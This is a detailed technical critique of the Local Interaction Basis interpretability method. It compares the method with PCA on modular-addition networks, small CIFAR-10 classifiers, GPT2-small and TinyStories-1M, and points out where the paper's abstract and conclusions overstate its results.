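| Total without seed 4 | 2 | 9 | 61 | 63 |

LIB had fewer irrelevant directions than PCA in every network, so the difference doesn't depend on seed 4, the network that supplied six of PCA's fifteen irrelevant directions. This is LIB's clearest advantage on modular addition, and the one its construction came closest to guaranteeing.

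Its practical value is harder to judge, because someone who looked only at PCA's first fifteen directions would not have seen any of the irrelevant ones. PCA orders directions by how much variance they hold, so each irrelevant direction holds at most one sixteenth of the variance, about 6%.

The team also removed whole directions to see how many each network needed to stay above 99.9% accuracy. The networks usually needed slightly fewer LIB directions than PCA directions, but the difference depended heavily on the seed.

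### Directions with a single frequency

A direction passed the monosemanticity test if more than 90% of its variance was in a single Fourier term. The test covered the top ten directions in each of three layers, or 30 per network. Over the five networks, 74 of 150 LIB directions passed, compared with 68 for PCA.

LIB's lead comes entirely from seed 4, where PCA had only five such directions and LIB had thirteen. In the other four networks, PCA had 63 of 120 and LIB had 61. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced the advantage they first saw for LIB in the embedding layer to seed 4, and concluded that LIB directions are not clearly more monosemantic.

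The test is also stricter than its purpose requires. The team wanted directions that mostly represent one frequency, but they measured the share of one Fourier term. If attention adds the points for x and y, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, the natural directions after it are sums such as cos 7x + cos 7y. Such a direction contains only frequency 7, but it fails the 90% test because each of its two waves has half the variance. Counting by frequency might have given higher totals for both bases. Near the output, mixed directions need not be a fault, because the unembedding can work with mixtures. The team expected single frequencies mainly before attention, because multiplying waves of different frequencies produces terms that don't help with addition.

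### Why PCA finds the frequencies too

In the abstract, Bushnaq and colleagues present modular addition as a success for LIB over PCA, which obscures how well PCA did. PCA doesn't use gradients or any other information about what the network does with a direction, yet about half of its leading directions were nearly pure waves. The paper doesn't explain why, but a short calculation suggests a reason.

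Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of waves, each along its own direction:

$$f(s) = \sum_k \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k s}{113}\right)u_k + \sin\left(\frac{2\pi k s}{113}\right)v_k\right].$$

Here s is the sum x + y, and the lengths of the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give the strengths of the waves. As s runs through all 113 remainders, each wave has an average of zero and a variance of 1/2, and any two waves have a covariance of zero. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

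$$G = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(u_k u_k^{\top} + v_k v_k^{\top}\right).$$

If all the vectors are at right angles, multiplying $G$ by $u_k$ rescales $u_k$ by half its squared length, so $u_k$ is an eigenvector of $G$. PCA returns the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and therefore separates the frequencies as long as different frequencies have different strengths. The same argument holds for separate waves in x and y, which are also uncorrelated over the full set of pairs.

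When two waves have equal strength, PCA can return any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane. This is a problem only if the waves have different frequencies, because each direction may then mix the two frequencies. A mixture of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency is still a wave of that frequency, with a different phase.

Principal components can also mix waves of nearly equal strength if the waves' directions aren't quite perpendicular. For example, if two waves of different frequencies have directions 80 degrees apart and one is twice as strong as the other, each of the two principal components still gets 98.7% of its variance from a single wave. If the waves are equally strong, the first component lies halfway between them and gets half of its variance from each.

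The conditions for success are easy to meet here. In a space of 128 dimensions, even two random directions are typically within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. The team computed PCA on 30% of the inputs, so the waves are not exactly uncorrelated, but with more than 3,800 inputs the remaining correlations should be only one or two percent. The condition on strengths is the least secure, because three of the five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied reached the logits with similar amplitudes of about 42, 44 and 45.

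PCA might have done poorly on seed 4 because two waves in the embedding were almost equally strong, although no published measurement tests this. LIB can separate two equally strong waves if the next layer responds more to one than to the other. If that layer responds equally to both, LIB has the same difficulty as PCA, so neither method is guaranteed to find pure frequencies.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) provides independent evidence that plain linear algebra can separate the frequencies. It examined a different kind of network trained on the same type of task and found that the singular vectors of the unembedding matrix came in consecutive pairs, each pair with a distinct frequency. This is expected if each frequency has its own plane and different frequencies have different strengths. However, the paper decomposed weights instead of activations,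 so it supports the general argument but not the details for PCA.

Modular addition is an easy test for PCA because the inputs cover every combination of two numbers exactly once, which makes the waves uncorrelated. This leaves LIB little room to improve on PCA. Features in most other tasks aren't guaranteed to be uncorrelated, so PCA's success here is weak evidence that it would do well elsewhere.

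### Fewer edges across attention

LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9% across attention in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

If each basis were equally likely to come out ahead on any given network, LIB would do so on all five about once in 32 tries. The attention result is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but five networks are too few to make it strong evidence, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it tentative. The MLP result is about what chance would give.

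Training had already made the networks very sparse before either basis was computed. In the network with seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, out of a possible 16,384 between two layers of 128 directions.

These results are weaker than the paper's abstract and conclusion suggest. According to the abstract, LIB found features that "interact more sparsely" on the modular addition and CIFAR-10 networks. But the list of findings at the start of the results section includes sparser interactions only for CIFAR-10 and for most layers of the language models. According to the conclusion, LIB's representations of the toy networks are more interpretable than PCA's, but in the list of findings the two are about equally interpretable on modular addition. The detailed results support the list.

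The team used the same network, seed 0, to compare LIB with its predecessor, the global interaction basis, which uses gradients to the final layer instead of the next one. The global version needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, almost the same numbers as LIB. The two methods found very similar but not identical directions, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret.

This agreement supports using LIB, which takes less compute than the global basis, at least for small networks. But the test could not have revealed much of a difference. The two definitions coincide in the layer just before the final one, because the next layer is the final layer, and a network this short has few other layers where they could differ. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the global basis on TinyStories-1M, a small language model, and found it similar to LIB there too.

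### Modules for the frequencies

The last test was whether a search for modules would group the directions by frequency. It did for one network, the paper's main example, where the modules mostly separate the three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The graph shows only the directions and edges needed to keep accuracy above 99.9%, which makes the groups easy to see.

This example is the best of five. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the network because it was the simplest, and Apollo Research calls the graph a "cherry picked result" in its summary. The team also tuned the resolution of the search to 0.5, which favours fewer and larger modules. The other networks had less clear modules, and the team concluded that the method doesn't find modules reliably.

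The failures on the other networks are more likely to have come from the basis, the edge strengths or the search than from a lack of modules. Nanda and colleagues sorted the 433 single-frequency neurons in their network by frequency and found that each group affected the logits almost only through the cosine and sine of its own frequency. The logit formula also requires separate frequencies, since it adds the waves without multiplying one frequency by another. The networks in the LIB paper had the same architecture and did the same task, so they very likely had modules of this kind.

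It is impossible to tell from the published results which of these caused the problem. A direction that mixes two frequencies connects two modules, and about half of the leading LIB directions fell short of the 90% mark, although some of those may contain one frequency in two waves. Taking the logarithm of the edges before the search also gives weak connections between modules more weight relative to strong ones within them. Bushnaq and colleagues coloured the PCA graphs by module too, but they don't compare the modules in the two bases, so it is unclear whether LIB's second rotation helped or hurt.

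The tuned resolution matters most when someone uses the method on an unfamiliar network. The frequencies in modular addition are known in advance, so a researcher can try several settings and keep the one that separates them. Without a known answer to check against, the researcher has no comparable way to choose a setting.

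## CIFAR-10: a small image classifier and its animal-or-vehicle direction

On modular addition, LIB could improve only slightly on PCA because the waves that the network uses are uncorrelated over its inputs. The features that an image classifier uses may be correlated, and the gradients should help if the directions in which the pixels vary most matter little to the classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues' second test used small networks that sort photographs into ten classes, and LIB beat PCA in every one.

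### The networks

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 images, of which 1,000 are for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

The networks are fully connected, so every neuron receives every value from the previous layer. The 3,072 pixel values feed into two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons each, followed by ten outputs, one for each class. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five of these networks from different seeds. The networks reached between 46.6% and 48.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with 10% for random guessing. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and has no hidden layers, gets about 41%,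 according to the LIB paper.

This is poor for an image classifier. A fully connected network receives an image as a list of numbers and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference to it, as Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) note in *Scaling MLPs*. Convolutional networks do have this information because they apply the same small filter all over the image. The one that Bachmann and colleagues trained for comparison got 93.2%. Bushnaq and colleagues considered adapting LIB to convolutional networks out of scope.

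The LIB networks score low partly because of their architecture and partly because they are tiny. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 57% with a fully connected network with two layers of 4,000 ReLU neurons. Bachmann and colleagues got 54% to 58% from networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, 75% when they added altered copies of the training images, and about 95% after pre-training on roughly 12 million other images.

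A network with low accuracy can still be a fair test, since a good method should be able to describe whatever a network computes, including its mistakes. But low accuracy limits what there is to find. Bushnaq and colleagues expected their networks to use simple cues such as hue and brightness instead of relationships between neighbouring pixels, although they didn't check this. We therefore can't infer much from success here about vision networks that detect curves, textures or parts of objects.

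Another reason for caution is that LIB may have had an easy task. LIB provably gives one connection per feature in linear networks, so it should do well if the CIFAR-10 networks compute something close to a linear function. They beat logistic regression, which is linear apart from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, by only six or seven percentage points. This small gap doesn't prove that the networks are close to linear, because two classifiers can get similar scores in different ways.

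### How few edges the networks need

To measure sparsity, the team removed edges, weakest first, for as long as accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of adjacent layers in all five networks, whereas the result across the MLP on modular addition had been mixed. With LIB, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. Between the two hidden layers, that is about 0.7% of the 3,600 possible edges.

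Part of this advantage follows from how LIB works. If we record the activations after the ReLU, as the paper's notation implies, the step from the second hidden layer to the outputs is linear. Each LIB feature in the second hidden layer then feeds exactly one output feature, by the theorem for linear layers. There are ten outputs, so LIB should need at most ten edges here whatever the network has learned, which PCA doesn't guarantee. The figure of 25 can therefore only be an upper bound for this step.

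LIB also has a built-in advantage over PCA at the input. The 60 neurons in the first hidden layer can respond to at most 60 independent directions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, and LIB drops all the others. PCA can keep thousands of pixel directions, and a single neuron may depend slightly on hundreds of those.

The comparison between the two hidden layers is therefore the most informative. Both bases have at most 60 directions in each layer, and because of the ReLU, the outcome can't be derived from a theorem. LIB needed fewer edges between these layers in all five networks.

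The count of 25 edges is also a limited measure of how simple the network is, because it leaves out the work of understanding the LIB directions in the input layer, each of which is a pattern of weights over all 3,072 pixel values. The threshold also applies only to total accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, 0.1 percentage points is ten images, but the pruned network could change its answer on several hundred images and still pass, as long as about as many answers became right as became wrong. Counting how often the pruned and original networks give the same answer would be a stricter test, but the paper doesn't report this.

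### One direction for animals and vehicles

The full interaction graph for seed 0 looks fairly dense, but the team noticed a path of thick edges along the bottom of the drawing. The features on this path interacted strongly with each other and had a large effect on the output. The path stood out partly because each line's width was proportional to the square of the edge's strength, so an edge twice as strong was drawn four times as thick. The features on the path all turned out to distinguish animals from vehicles.

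The team measured how well they separated animals from vehicles with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen vehicle. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every animal scores higher than every vehicle.

For example, suppose three animals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two vehicles score 0.5 and 0.1. The animal scores higher in five of the six animal-vehicle pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

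The researchers scored each image using the whole network's output by adding up the probabilities it gave to the animal classes and to the vehicle classes. This had an AUROC of 0.946 and put 88.2% of images in the right group. They then used only the single LIB direction in the final layer as the score, which had an AUROC of 0.932. Given one animal image and one vehicle image, the full output ranks them in the wrong order 5.4% of the time, and the single direction does so 6.8% of the time.

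In every layer, LIB found one direction that separated animals from vehicles. In the input layer, this direction is a pattern of pixel values. The team compared the AUROCs, averaged over the five networks, of the four directions in each basis that best separated the two groups. One LIB direction stood out, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

Spreading the animal-or-vehicle distinction across several directions lowers the AUROC of each one. Suppose the scores of animals and vehicles form two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.932 then means that their averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. If four independent directions share this separation equally, the averages are only half as far apart along each one, and each has an AUROC of about 0.77. The layer still contains all the information, but each direction alone is only a mediocre animal detector.

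The paper describes CIFAR-10 as having five animal classes and five vehicle classes, but Krizhevsky's list has six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicles. The mistake is probably only in the text, not in the analysis. If the analysis had counted one kind of animal as a vehicle, a tenth of the images would have had the wrong group label. A network that grouped this animal with the others would then have needed to get 98% of the remaining images right to reach 88.2% overall, which is hard to believe of a network this weak. That accuracy would be consistent with such an error only if the network tended to mistake that animal for a vehicle.

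Other work makes it more plausible that the networks use this distinction. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that a fully connected network trained to separate four CIFAR-10 vehicles from four animals (leaving out birds and horses) had an error of about 8%, although the same network got about 37% wrong on the full set of classes. When trained on the original ten classes, such a network still mostly labelled animals as animals and objects as objects, even when it mistook a dog for a cat.

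*Stiffness* (2019) found a similar grouping in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. It measured whether a training step that improves the network on one image also improves it on another, and the classes fell roughly into living and non-living things. Coarse groups like these therefore aren't limited to tiny networks, though we can't infer from this whether a larger network would represent the distinction with one direction.

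### Testing the direction with the true label

The animal-or-vehicle label explains only 54% of the variance in the direction. Bushnaq and colleagues considered whether the remaining 46% was noise or whether the direction had a second function.

We should expect about 54% from the AUROC. With the same two bell curves, 2.1 standard deviations apart, and 60% of the images showing animals, the variance due to the label is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2.1², or about 1.06 times the variance within each group. The label should then explain about 52% of the total variance. So the 54% mostly reflects the same overlap between the two groups, and it doesn't help us decide between noise and a second function.

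To test the direction, the team replaced its activation on each image with the average over all animal images or all vehicle images, depending on the image's true label, and ran the rest of the network as usual. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They took this as evidence that they had interpreted the direction correctly.

But the intervention gives the network part of the answer. A network that scores cat and truck about equally will do better when given the information that the image shows an animal, so we should expect some improvement. The important comparison is with the improvement from a perfect animal-or-vehicle label.

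We can estimate this from the published numbers. To name the right class, the network generally has to get the group right, which it does 88.2% of the time, and then pick the right class within the group. If $p$ is its success rate at this second step, then

$$0.882 \times p \approx 0.476, \qquad p \approx 0.54.$$

With a perfect label the first step would always succeed, and accuracy would be about 54%. The intervention reached 54.6%.

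The 54% estimate assumes that the network would do as well on the images it used to put in the wrong group, 11.8% of the total, as it does on the rest. It may be too high, because those images are probably harder than average. If the network could only guess within the right group, it would get one in six of those animals and one in four of those vehicles right, and overall accuracy would rise only to about 50%. If it got all of those images right, overall accuracy would be about 59%.

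The estimate also has an error in the other direction, because the 88.2% comes from adding up probabilities, and the network's top answer can be in the wrong group even when the sum favours the right one. For example, the network might give a picture of an animal 20% each for cat, dog and frog and 40% for ship. The animals together have 60%, but the answer is ship, and a perfect label would correct this too. The estimate is too rough for the difference between 54% and 54.6% to mean anything.

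The match is still good evidence that the network uses this direction to tell animals from vehicles. Correcting a single number per image produced roughly the gain we would expect from a perfect label. Overwriting the direction would have changed nothing if it merely correlated with the label and the later layers ignored it, and it should have produced only part of the gain if those layers relied just as much on several other directions for the same distinction.

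The direction may still have other functions. The intervention erases all the differences between images in the same group. If some of these differences helped the network tell a ship from a truck, erasing them would reduce its accuracy, but the gain from the true label could hide the loss. For example, a gain of nine percentage points and a loss of two would produce the observed gain of seven.

A better test would replace the activation with the average for the group that the network itself predicted, which adds no outside information. If accuracy stayed at 47.6%, the remaining variance would be unnecessary, and if it fell, the direction would also be doing something else. The paper reports neither this test nor the effect of removing the direction altogether, which would be the most direct check on the claim that the direction is "almost solely responsible" for telling animals from vehicles.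 The gain in accuracy appears to come from one network, and the paper doesn't specify which layer the team changed.

### Why PCA does worse here

This is LIB's clearest success over PCA, and the theory explains it. Photographs differ most in overall brightness and in broad changes of light across the frame, so PCA puts those directions first, but a bright photograph may show either a dog or a ship. The cues that separate animals from vehicles can be spread across many principal components, some of them small.

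Suppose the pixels have just two principal components, a brightness b with a standard deviation of 3 and a colour contrast c with a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer responds only to b/3 + c. PCA returns b and c, each of which accounts for half the variance of b/3 + c. LIB first whitens the two components, after which the gradient points equally along both. It then returns b/3 + c as a single direction and drops the direction at right angles to it.

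The gradients matter more in the earlier layers than in the second hidden layer. Because the final step is linear, PCA on the ten outputs would have produced features with the same values as the LIB features in the second hidden layer. One of these features separates animals from vehicles, which isn't surprising. A network that often confuses cats with dogs but seldom with trucks will tend to raise and lower its animal scores together, so the contrast between the two groups accounts for much of the variation in its outputs. Two layers of ReLUs lie between the pixels and the outputs, so PCA on the outputs can't identify which pattern of pixels matters.

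LIB also found the direction without any label for the two groups. The training labels name only the ten classes, and LIB used only the trained network's activations and gradients, so the researchers could discover the grouping from the graph instead of searching for it. But the grouping was easy to recognise, since anyone who reads the list of classes might think of it. The paper does not interpret any other direction in the CIFAR-10 networks. Its list of findings cites these networks as evidence that modularity analysis can help find circuits, but the results describe only the path of thick edges, which the researchers found by eye.

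## Language models: GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M

The class names made the animal-or-vehicle direction in the CIFAR-10 networks easy to recognise. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model represents, so a method that found the right directions without such a list would be especially useful for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues ran LIB on GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. They could explain a few directions that track a token's position in the text, but PCA found those too, and they could make little sense of most of the other directions they looked at.

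### The models and the data

GPT2-small is the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. It has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, and its activations have a width of 768 at each position in the text. The team gives its size as 85 million parameters, which excludes the tables that turn tokens and positions into activations; the usual figure of 124 million includes them. TinyStories-1M has the same basic design but only 8 blocks and a width of 64, and it was trained on short, simple stories.

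The second half of LIB takes far more compute than the first. PCA needs only the activations, which the model computes whenever it processes text, while the second rotation needs Jacobians, the gradients between each pair of adjacent layers. For GPT2-small, the team ran PCA on 50,000 sequences (about 51 million tokens) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They computed the Jacobians on only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens), which took about 24 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. For TinyStories-1M, they used 99% of the story dataset for PCA and 10 million tokens for the Jacobians, and kept the last 1% of the stories for testing.

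TinyStories-1M got about twenty times as much text as GPT2-small, although its estimate was much easier. LIB takes its second rotation from a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each direction. This matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries at GPT2-small's width of 768, but only 2,080 at TinyStories-1M's width of 64. Tokens from the same sequence also tend to be about the same subject, so five hundred sequences of web text cover few subjects, and a feature that matters only in recipes or court reports might hardly appear.

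### A transformer as a chain of layers

LIB assumes that each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone. A standard transformer doesn't fit this description because its residual stream carries activations past the attention layers and MLPs, each of which reads the stream and adds its output to it. The team rewrote the model, without changing the function it computes, so that every layer takes the stream as part of its input and passes it on. In the code, *rib (LIB)*, each module takes the unmodified output of the one before it, so a researcher can build a graph around any section of the model.

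After this change, much of what each layer does is copy its input. If a layer only copied its input, LIB would give it the same basis as the next layer, because the activations and gradients would pass through unchanged. We should therefore expect neighbouring layers of a transformer to have similar LIB directions, whatever those directions represent.

Layer norm, which the modular addition networks lacked, needed separate treatment. At each position, it transforms the list of activations x into

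$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries in the list, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, researchers can fold everything here into the neighbouring layers except the division by $\sigma$. The division is a problem for an interaction graph because every feature contributes to $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ rescales every feature. A graph that treats layer norm as one step can have an edge from each of 768 features to each of 768 others, or 589,824 edges, for an operation that does little more than rescale a list.

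The team split layer norm into two steps. The first computes the variance and appends it to the residual stream as an extra feature, which LIB leaves untransformed. The second divides all the other features by the standard deviation. Each step needs two edges per feature, one to pass the feature along and one to or from the variance, so the two steps together need about 3,000 edges. Each block has six sets of edges: one across attention, one across the MLP, and two for each of its two layer norms.

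Later work suggests that this treatment hid little of importance. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim from the LIB team, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one layer norm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. GPT2-small without layer norm ended with a loss on OpenWebText only 0.07 higher than a version that kept layer norm and had the same extra training. They also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation. Its accuracy did not improve significantly without layer norm, although earlier publications had suggested it would. LIB also depends on gradients, so removing layer norm would have given simpler graphs but not necessarily more accurate edges.

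### Random signs instead of full Jacobians

A transformer's Jacobians cover all pairs of positions, so they take a lot of computation. A backward pass, the standard calculation of gradients, gives the derivatives of one number with respect to all the inputs at once. The whole Jacobian for one sequence of 1,024 tokens would therefore have required a pass for each of 768 features at each position, or nearly 800,000 passes.

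Summing the outputs across positions with random signs reduces this to one backward pass per feature. This works because LIB uses only sums of products of the Jacobian's entries.

For example, suppose an activation affects a feature at two positions, with gradients of 3 and 1. LIB needs the sum of the squares, 9 + 1 = 10. If the two random signs are the same, the shortcut gives (3 + 1)² = 16, and if they differ, it gives (3 − 1)² = 4. Neither is correct, but their average is 10. In general, for gradients $a_s$ and signs $\phi_s$,

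$$\Big(\sum_s \phi_s a_s\Big)^2=\sum_s a_s^2+\sum_{s\neq s'}\phi_s\phi_{s'}\,a_s a_{s'}.$$

The last sum averages to zero because the signs are independent. Products of gradients for two different directions work the same way. Physicists call this method stochastic sources and use it in lattice simulations of quarks and gluons.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the shortcut for both the edges and the basis. They drew signs only once per sequence, because a second draw takes as much compute as a first draw on a new sequence, which adds new text as well as new signs. The shortcut is exact for MLPs, because an MLP handles each position separately, so the cross terms are zero. They also tried random signs across features, but the error was large even with as many draws as features, so they kept the full sum over features.

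If running time is proportional to the number of backward passes, the exact calculation would have taken about 1,000 times as long, or nearly three years on one GPU. With the shortcut, matching the 10 million tokens used for TinyStories-1M would have taken about 480 GPU-hours. The team chose not to use that many tokens, for reasons that depend on the sparsity results.

### Directions for position

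LIB orders its directions by their influence on the next layer, and in GPT2-small the first four all track position in the text. The team plotted them for block 6 and found similar patterns in most other layers. The first direction separates position 0, the start of the sequence, from every other position. The second changes steadily with position, and the third and fourth oscillate. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these four directions.

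A steady rise combined with two waves traces out a helix, and researchers already knew that GPT2-small contained one. The model gets position information from a table with a row of 768 numbers for each of 1,024 positions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on this table and found that three dimensions explain 90% of its variance. In these dimensions, the rows form a helix, except the one for position 0, which is an outlier.

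This table only supplies the model's input, but the structure persists in later layers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits each activation vector into an overall average, an average for its position, an average for its sequence and a remainder. In GPT-2, the positional part often formed a spiral and took up about 11 dimensions. On OpenWebText, its largest singular value averaged 84% of the largest singular value of the centred activations, so GPT-2's activations vary most along a direction that largely represents position. The positional part was also nearly perpendicular to the sequence part.

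PCA does well under these conditions for the same reason that it separated the waves in modular addition, so it unsurprisingly found very similar position directions. The four directions LIB found show that it can recover something real in a language model, but they give no reason to prefer LIB to PCA.

They also reveal little about language. Song and Zhong found a similar positional structure in GPT-2 given computer code and in BLOOM, another language model, given random tokens. Position would not necessarily come first in other models, either. In Llama 2, on the same web text, the largest singular value of the positional part was only 14% of the largest singular value of the total.

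The direction for position 0 must have an extreme value there to rank so high. If a direction is zero at 1,023 of 1,024 positions, its value at the remaining one has to be 32 times the standard deviation of an ordinary direction to match that direction's variance. Baroni and colleagues found that activations in GPT-2 models do consistently have a higher variance at the first position, and they excluded it when calculating the typical size of the activations.

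### Directions for words

To interpret the other directions, the team looked at passages that gave each one its highest and lowest values, and at passages from four ranges in between. The paper's examples all come from the start of block 6.

The team presents direction 105 as somewhat interpretable. Its highest values fall mostly on the first token of a surname or brand name, as in "Ted Nugent", "Greg Nicotero" and "Tupperware". Some passages in the next range down also contain surnames, such as "John C. Wright", but others are unrelated to names.

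Direction 109 shows more clearly how extreme examples can mislead. Most of its top examples are the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card, and several others are surnames that begin with H. The low end is mostly the token "cos" and similar tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues think the direction probably doesn't track names beginning with H, although the extremes alone might suggest it does, and they worry that outliers in the dataset dominate such examples. Tracking these names also wouldn't explain the passages in the middle.

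The team also looked at three randomly chosen directions and found no clear meaning for two of them, 82 and 477. The most negative values of the third, direction 304, fall on words related to watching, but this explanation fails for intermediate values and at the positive end.

A direction's top examples can mislead. Suppose a direction gets a value of 10 from one particular word, which is one token in 1,000, and many unrelated sources make a combined contribution with a variance of 1 across all tokens. The strongest examples would almost all be that word, because the combined contribution of the other sources hardly ever reaches 5. Yet the word would account for only 9% of the direction's variance. An interpretation based on it would fit the top examples but miss most of what the direction carries to the next layer.

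LIB directions are also hard to interpret because they have a meaningful value on every token. Zero is only the average, so an explanation has to cover negative values as well as positive ones. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is zero on most tokens, so an explanation has to cover only the few on which it is active. Position predicts the values of the position directions across their whole range, but none of the five word directions in the paper has an explanation that covers its whole range.

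This difference may be part of why Bushnaq and colleagues found autoencoder features easier to interpret than LIB's. They call this judgement subjective and report no scores or blind ratings to support it. They compared LIB with PCA just as informally, by looking at both sets of directions. They found the two about equally hard to interpret and concluded that the second rotation didn't help as they had hoped. Five directions are a small sample from a layer of 768, although the team put a larger random selection from all layers online. They suggest testing an interpretation by writing new prompts and looking at more of the intermediate passages, but consider a detailed analysis out of scope.

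### The interaction graph

The team drew the LIB graph for block 6, which they picked arbitrarily, and report that the other blocks look similar. The edges through the layer norms are mostly one-to-one, which is what the split was meant to achieve. The first step copies its input and the second divides everything by the same number, so neither should mix features. The exceptions are the edges to and from the variance. The direction for position 0 influences the variance by far the most, as we would expect from the unusual size of the activations there.

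Across attention, the directions for position 0 and for the steady change with position connect strongly to most outputs. This is plausible, since attention patterns in many heads depend partly on position. Song and Zhong found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the attention score is highest for the current token at over 80% of positions. Because this part changes smoothly with position, it is also relatively high for nearby tokens.

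The edges across attention and the MLP were fairly dense, and Bushnaq and colleagues found no straightforward interpretation when they inspected them by hand. They also found no path like the animal-or-vehicle path in the CIFAR-10 network.

The drawing is a poor guide to the graph's density. It includes only the first 50 directions in each layer, so it can show at most 2,500 of the roughly 590,000 possible edges in a set. It also draws each edge with a thickness proportional to the square root of its strength, whereas the graphs for the toy networks used the square. An edge a tenth as strong as another is about a third as thick in the GPT2-small drawing, but only a hundredth as thick in the CIFAR-10 one. This makes weak edges much more visible in the language model's graph and explains some of the difference in appearance.

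There is even less evidence about modules. In the conclusion, the team reports finding no evidence of modularity in the language models' graphs. The team promises a test of modularity at the start of the language-model results, but the section it refers to covers only sparsity. The paper gives no modularity scores, groupings or resolution settings for either model. The negative result is believable, given how unreliable the search was on modular addition, but readers can't tell how thoroughly the team looked.

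### How many edges remain

Removing edges measures a graph's density more reliably than looking at a drawing of it. In GPT2-small, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the edges across an attention layer or an MLP, in either basis, before the loss rose by 0.1. They could usually remove slightly more with LIB than with PCA, but the results were noisy. LIB did better in some early attention layers and most MLPs.

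These percentages sound high, but they leave a lot of edges. If both layers have 768 directions, there are 589,824 possible edges between them.

| Edges removed | Edges left | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 118,000 | 154 |
| 90% | about 59,000 | 77 |
| 95% | about 29,500 | 38 |

The true counts may be higher, because some layers in the rewritten transformer hold a normalised copy of the stream next to the original. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 networks needed about 25 edges between each pair of layers. The simplest modular addition network needed 82 edges across its MLP, fewer than one for each of its 128 directions.

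The allowed rise in loss, 0.1, was also generous. Baroni and colleagues measured losses on OpenWebText of 3.10 for GPT2-small and 2.81 for GPT2-medium, the next model up, so the allowed rise is about a third of the gap between them. When they removed every layer norm from GPT2-small, its loss rose by less than 0.1. The local interaction basis team also pruned one set of edges at a time and left the rest of the model intact. GPT2-small has 24 attention layers and MLPs in total, so if the increases added up, pruning all of them to this limit would raise the loss by 2.4. A graph that described the whole model at once would probably need many more edges than these figures suggest.

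In TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention layer and MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that LIB may work better on smaller models, or that the larger amount of text may have given a better basis. Their experiments can't separate these explanations because the two models differ in size, in the amount of text used to compute the basis, and in the kind of text they were trained on. Running LIB on TinyStories-1M with only 500 sequences would have taken little compute, and if its advantage had disappeared, that would have suggested that the amount of text was responsible.

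The team decided against using more text for GPT2-small because they thought even success would be of little use. An improvement like the one in TinyStories-1M might raise the share of removable edges from about 80% to about 90%. This would halve the remaining edges but still leave about 59,000 across one attention layer or MLP. A graph that size is too large to read by hand, and the team thought it was very unlikely to allow a fine-grained search for modules or a new kind of interpretability work. They also suspected that the features were in superposition, which more data would not fix.

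This is a reasonable way to decide what to do next, but the GPT2-small result could still understate LIB's advantage over PCA. A clear improvement with more data would have shown that LIB's second rotation does something useful in a real language model, even if the resulting graph was still too dense to read.

### Conflicting descriptions of the sparsity result

The authors described the sparsity result differently in different places.

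| Where | LIB compared with PCA |
|---|---|
| Abstract | No substantial improvement on language models |
| List of findings | Sparser in most layers of the language models |
| Results section | Slightly sparser in GPT2-small, but noisy |
| Appendix | Often sparser in the attention layers and MLPs of GPT2-small |
| Conclusion | Sparser in some layers of the language models |
| Forum summary | Slightly sparser in TinyStories-1M, "not at all" in GPT2-small |

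The last row comes from Apollo Research, whose website has the same wording. That description conflicts with the results section, where GPT2-small improved a little. The other descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the list of findings would think that LIB had mostly worked on language models, at least for sparsity.

The results section is the best guide, because it is closest to the measurements and mentions the noise. The noise also helps make sense of the forum version. If the two bases were equally good and each layer were an independent trial, LIB would still do better in at least eight of the 12 MLPs about one time in five. But the layers of a single model aren't independent, and the team had only one GPT2-small to test, compared with five networks for each toy task. A small lead in most MLPs is therefore weak evidence of a real advantage.

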